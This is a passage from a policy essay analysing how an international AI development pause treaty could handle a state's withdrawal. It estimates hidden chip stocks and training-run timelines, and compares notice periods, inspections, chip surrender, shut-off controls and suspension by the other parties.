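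But fear of a race also weakens the response to cheating. Gan tests a more dangerous version in which an open race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, even if the follower cheats. The follower therefore has no reason to expect a response, and no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

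A government may also fear its rival's AI more than its own, or believe its own engineers are more careful. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons within months of deciding to expand its own programme. Fear of the technology probably makes cheating less likely, but it doesn't justify leaving out inspections.

### How many chips a state could hide

Gan's follower secretly restarts its whole programme. A real government would have to use chips that inspectors didn't know about, and estimates of how many it might have vary widely.

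In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that hidden sites with the computing performance of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips are possible, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

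Plan A estimates that 1.5 percent of chips would escape tracing, or about 300,000 of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. China's government would not necessarily hide these chips from treaty inspectors. But if so many can go missing from the official record, a hidden stock of 100,000 is plausible, and 500,000, spread over several sites, is a reasonable bad case.

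If each H100-equivalent does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 100,000 of them can complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days, and 500,000 can complete it in about 23 days.

| Hidden chips | Warning if the run starts on the day of notice | Warning if the state waits out four months | Warning if the state waits out twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | 238 days | 481 days |
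| 500,000 | 23 days | 145 days | 388 days |

If a state with 100,000 hidden chips started work on the system the day it gave notice, it would finish about a week before a four-month notice period ended, or about eight months before a twelve-month period ended. The longer period would not delay it. If the state had started four months before giving notice, it would already have the finished system when it announced its exit.

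These times are probably too short, because they assume about the H100's full rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that the MIRI draft uses to count operations, and real training runs achieve less. At half that speed, the two runs would take 231 and 46 days. A four-month notice period would then end when the slower run was about half finished, and the state could lawfully complete it.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is probably about as large as the largest of 2026, or slightly smaller. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* cites earlier work on whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. That growth path implies roughly 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run in late 2026, though this is an inference from a trend. The MIRI limit is a thousand times lower than 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would reach it in under three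 hours.

### Plan A's estimate of more than a decade

A secret AI programme involves more than a single training run. Plan A calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. If that is right, a few months' notice hardly matters, because the other parties would have years to find the project.

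Gan's equations give a similar answer. In the model, the leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A hidden project would need about 15 years if it had 1.5 percent of the leader's initial computing power, spent all of it on research and never got more chips. The match is weak confirmation, because Gan took the 18-month figure from the same group that wrote Plan A.

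Both estimates apply to a state that stays in the treaty and keeps its project hidden. A state that leaves can also use the chips it had declared. By Gan's formula, if a country with the leader's full computing power restarted after a two-year pause, it would make the same progress in about 6.5 months. Running the hidden project during those two years would save it only about three weeks.

Plan A's estimate is therefore a fairly good argument that small hidden projects are not an urgent danger. It is much less informative about a state that hides some work and then leaves the treaty, because most of that state's computing power was never hidden.

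### Taking back the declared chips

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents. Suppose a country with that many chips expels the inspectors and can quickly put 475,000 of its declared chips to work on one training run. This figure rests on a guess that about a quarter of the declared stock would be available, since the rest may be spread across too many small sites or needed by the economy.

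The country first has to convert these chips, which may have been running existing AI systems for customers. The table shows how long it would need to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, counting from the day it expels the inspectors. If it also has 100,000 hidden chips, they start that day and the declared chips join them after conversion.

| Time to convert the declared chips | No hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
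|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 31 days | 26 days |
| 1 month | 54 days | 45 days |
| 2 months | 84 days | 70 days |
| 3 months | 114 days | 94 days |

The hidden chips save little time. If conversion takes a month, they let the country finish the run only nine days sooner. Even if inspectors had found every hidden chip, the country would be less than two months from completing the run. North Korea's sealed fuel rods posed the same problem, since inspectors knew where the rods were but could not stop the country from moving them.

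Cutting the conversion from three months to one saves 60 days, far more than the hidden chips do, so secret preparation that needs few chips is especially useful. A government could plan in advance which data centres to use and how to connect them, and have training software and data ready. Much of this might be lawful, as Japan's battleship plans were.

Staff would matter too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that those critical to the most advanced systems probably number in the hundreds. A government could quickly assemble a group that small, but the group is also small enough for other governments to notice if many members changed jobs at once.

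Better algorithms would shorten the run itself. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after three years the 475,000 declared chips could match the original 24-day run in about a day. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A secret discovery of that size would reduce the 116-day run on 100,000 hidden chips to 16 days.

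Research restrictions are an important part of any attempt to slow a fast exit, but they are hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services would notice a large project but might miss a few researchers using common hardware.

### What each remedy would change

The next table shows how the main remedies would affect this country, assuming that conversion takes a month. The figures are again the number of days from the expulsion of the inspectors to the end of the run.

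| Remedy | No hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 days | 45 days |
| Longer notice, which the country ignores | 54 days | 45 days |
| Inspectors close the hidden site before they have to leave | 54 days | 54 days |
| Country gives up half of the 475,000 chips, then stops cooperating | 79 days | 55 days |
| Rivals can disable all declared chips | No run | 116 days |
| Others suspend their own obligations at once | 54 days | 45 days |

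Longer notice works well against a country that obeys it. If the country has no hidden chips and doesn't start converting its declared ones until its notice expires, the others get 176 days of warning with four months' notice and 419 with twelve. But a country in the middle of secret work would ignore the rule, and the country that obeys it is often one with an honest reason to leave, like the member in Finke's example that needs to stay ahead of an outsider.

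**An inspection triggered by notice** would help most when the other parties don't know how far the departing country has got. The treaty should make the inspection automatic, because under the MIRI draft a departing United States or China could veto a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The country might still refuse to admit the inspectors, as Iran has done since 2025, but the refusal would itself be a warning within days. The inspection would have to be fast, because in the two-year case above, the inspectors and the governments waiting for their report would share three weeks.

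**Surrendering chips before exit** delays a country only to the extent that it cooperates. A country without hidden chips needs 25 more days if it gives up half of its usable chips and then stops. Deadlines for handing over the largest clusters first would add more delay, but the MIRI draft has none.

**Shut-off controls** have by far the largest effect. If they work, a country with no hidden chips can't complete the run, and one with 100,000 needs nearly four months. But they would have to cover old chips too. Plan A's kill switches are for chips added after the deal, so they would have no effect if the two million chips in this example were older.

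Whether a shutdown works also depends on who controls it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because a monitored facility's operator can cut power to all its chips from one point. After withdrawal, however, the operator answers to the country that is leaving, so the control would have to be built into the chips or held by a rival. Finke discusses proposals for members to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and hopes for something like this, but he assumes in his own analysis that members can't stop each other.

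A rival might also hesitate to use the switch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that in Plan A, each side can destroy the other's computing power only if it is willing to lose its own. The threat may deter a large violation, but a government is less likely to make that sacrifice over a small or doubtful one.

**Building data centres in third countries** would have much the same effect as shut-off controls without depending on unproven technology. A country that withdrew would lose access to its chips abroad but keep any at home, so this would work only if most of its chips were abroad. A government could start with new data centres, but moving existing ones would be slow and very expensive.

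**Immediate suspension by the others** does not slow the departing country, but it lets the others start at the same time. A rival that had twice as many usable declared chips and also needed a month to convert them would finish in 42 days, ahead of the departing country. If the rival had to wait out four months' notice first, it would finish months later.

Whether that counts as success depends on the treaty's purpose. Suspension is essential if members mainly want to keep a balance between themselves. But if they want to prevent dangerous AI altogether, which is the aim of the MIRI draft, a second country racing to build it makes matters worse. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent when both countries comply and 40 percent when they race.

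### False alarms and the reluctance to join

In Gan's example, inspectors never accuse an innocent country, but real inspectors sometimes would. Suppose the country being inspected is cheating in 100 of 1,000 cases. If inspectors catch 32 percent of the cheats in time, as in Gan's example at the start of the pause, and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the innocent countries, they raise 32 true alarms and 45 false ones. More than half of the alarms would be false, even with this fairly low error rate.

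This is a strong argument against any automatic response that can't be undone, such as destroying a data centre. An unnecessary inspection does little harm, and a suspension is easy to reverse in the early days, although the other side may have responded by then.

A notice of withdrawal is never a false alarm in the same sense, but other governments can't tell from it why the country is leaving. If they treated every notice as proof of a secret programme, a country with honest reasons would be safer leaving without notice, or not joining at all.

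Governments also have to want to join the treaty. They will be wary of strict exit terms partly because, as Finke points out, their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. In Gan's model, neither government will accept monitoring if the burden outweighs what it gains from cooperating. The real burden would be greater, because the model leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military and commercial secrets.

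The treaty's prospects are poor even without strict exit terms. According to Friedman, Plan A has only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening by its authors' individual estimates, and they put the chance that the deal would fall apart or be badly weakened within a decade at 48 percent. That risk makes it wise for governments to settle in advance who would control the chips if the deal failed, but it also makes them less willing to give a rival control over their own chips.

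Making membership more valuable could avoid some of this conflict. Gan considers a treaty that also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable to both countries, and extends the agreement's last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The requirement would give both countries a reason to stay that did not depend on a rival's power to switch off their chips, though it would not slow a country that had decided to leave.
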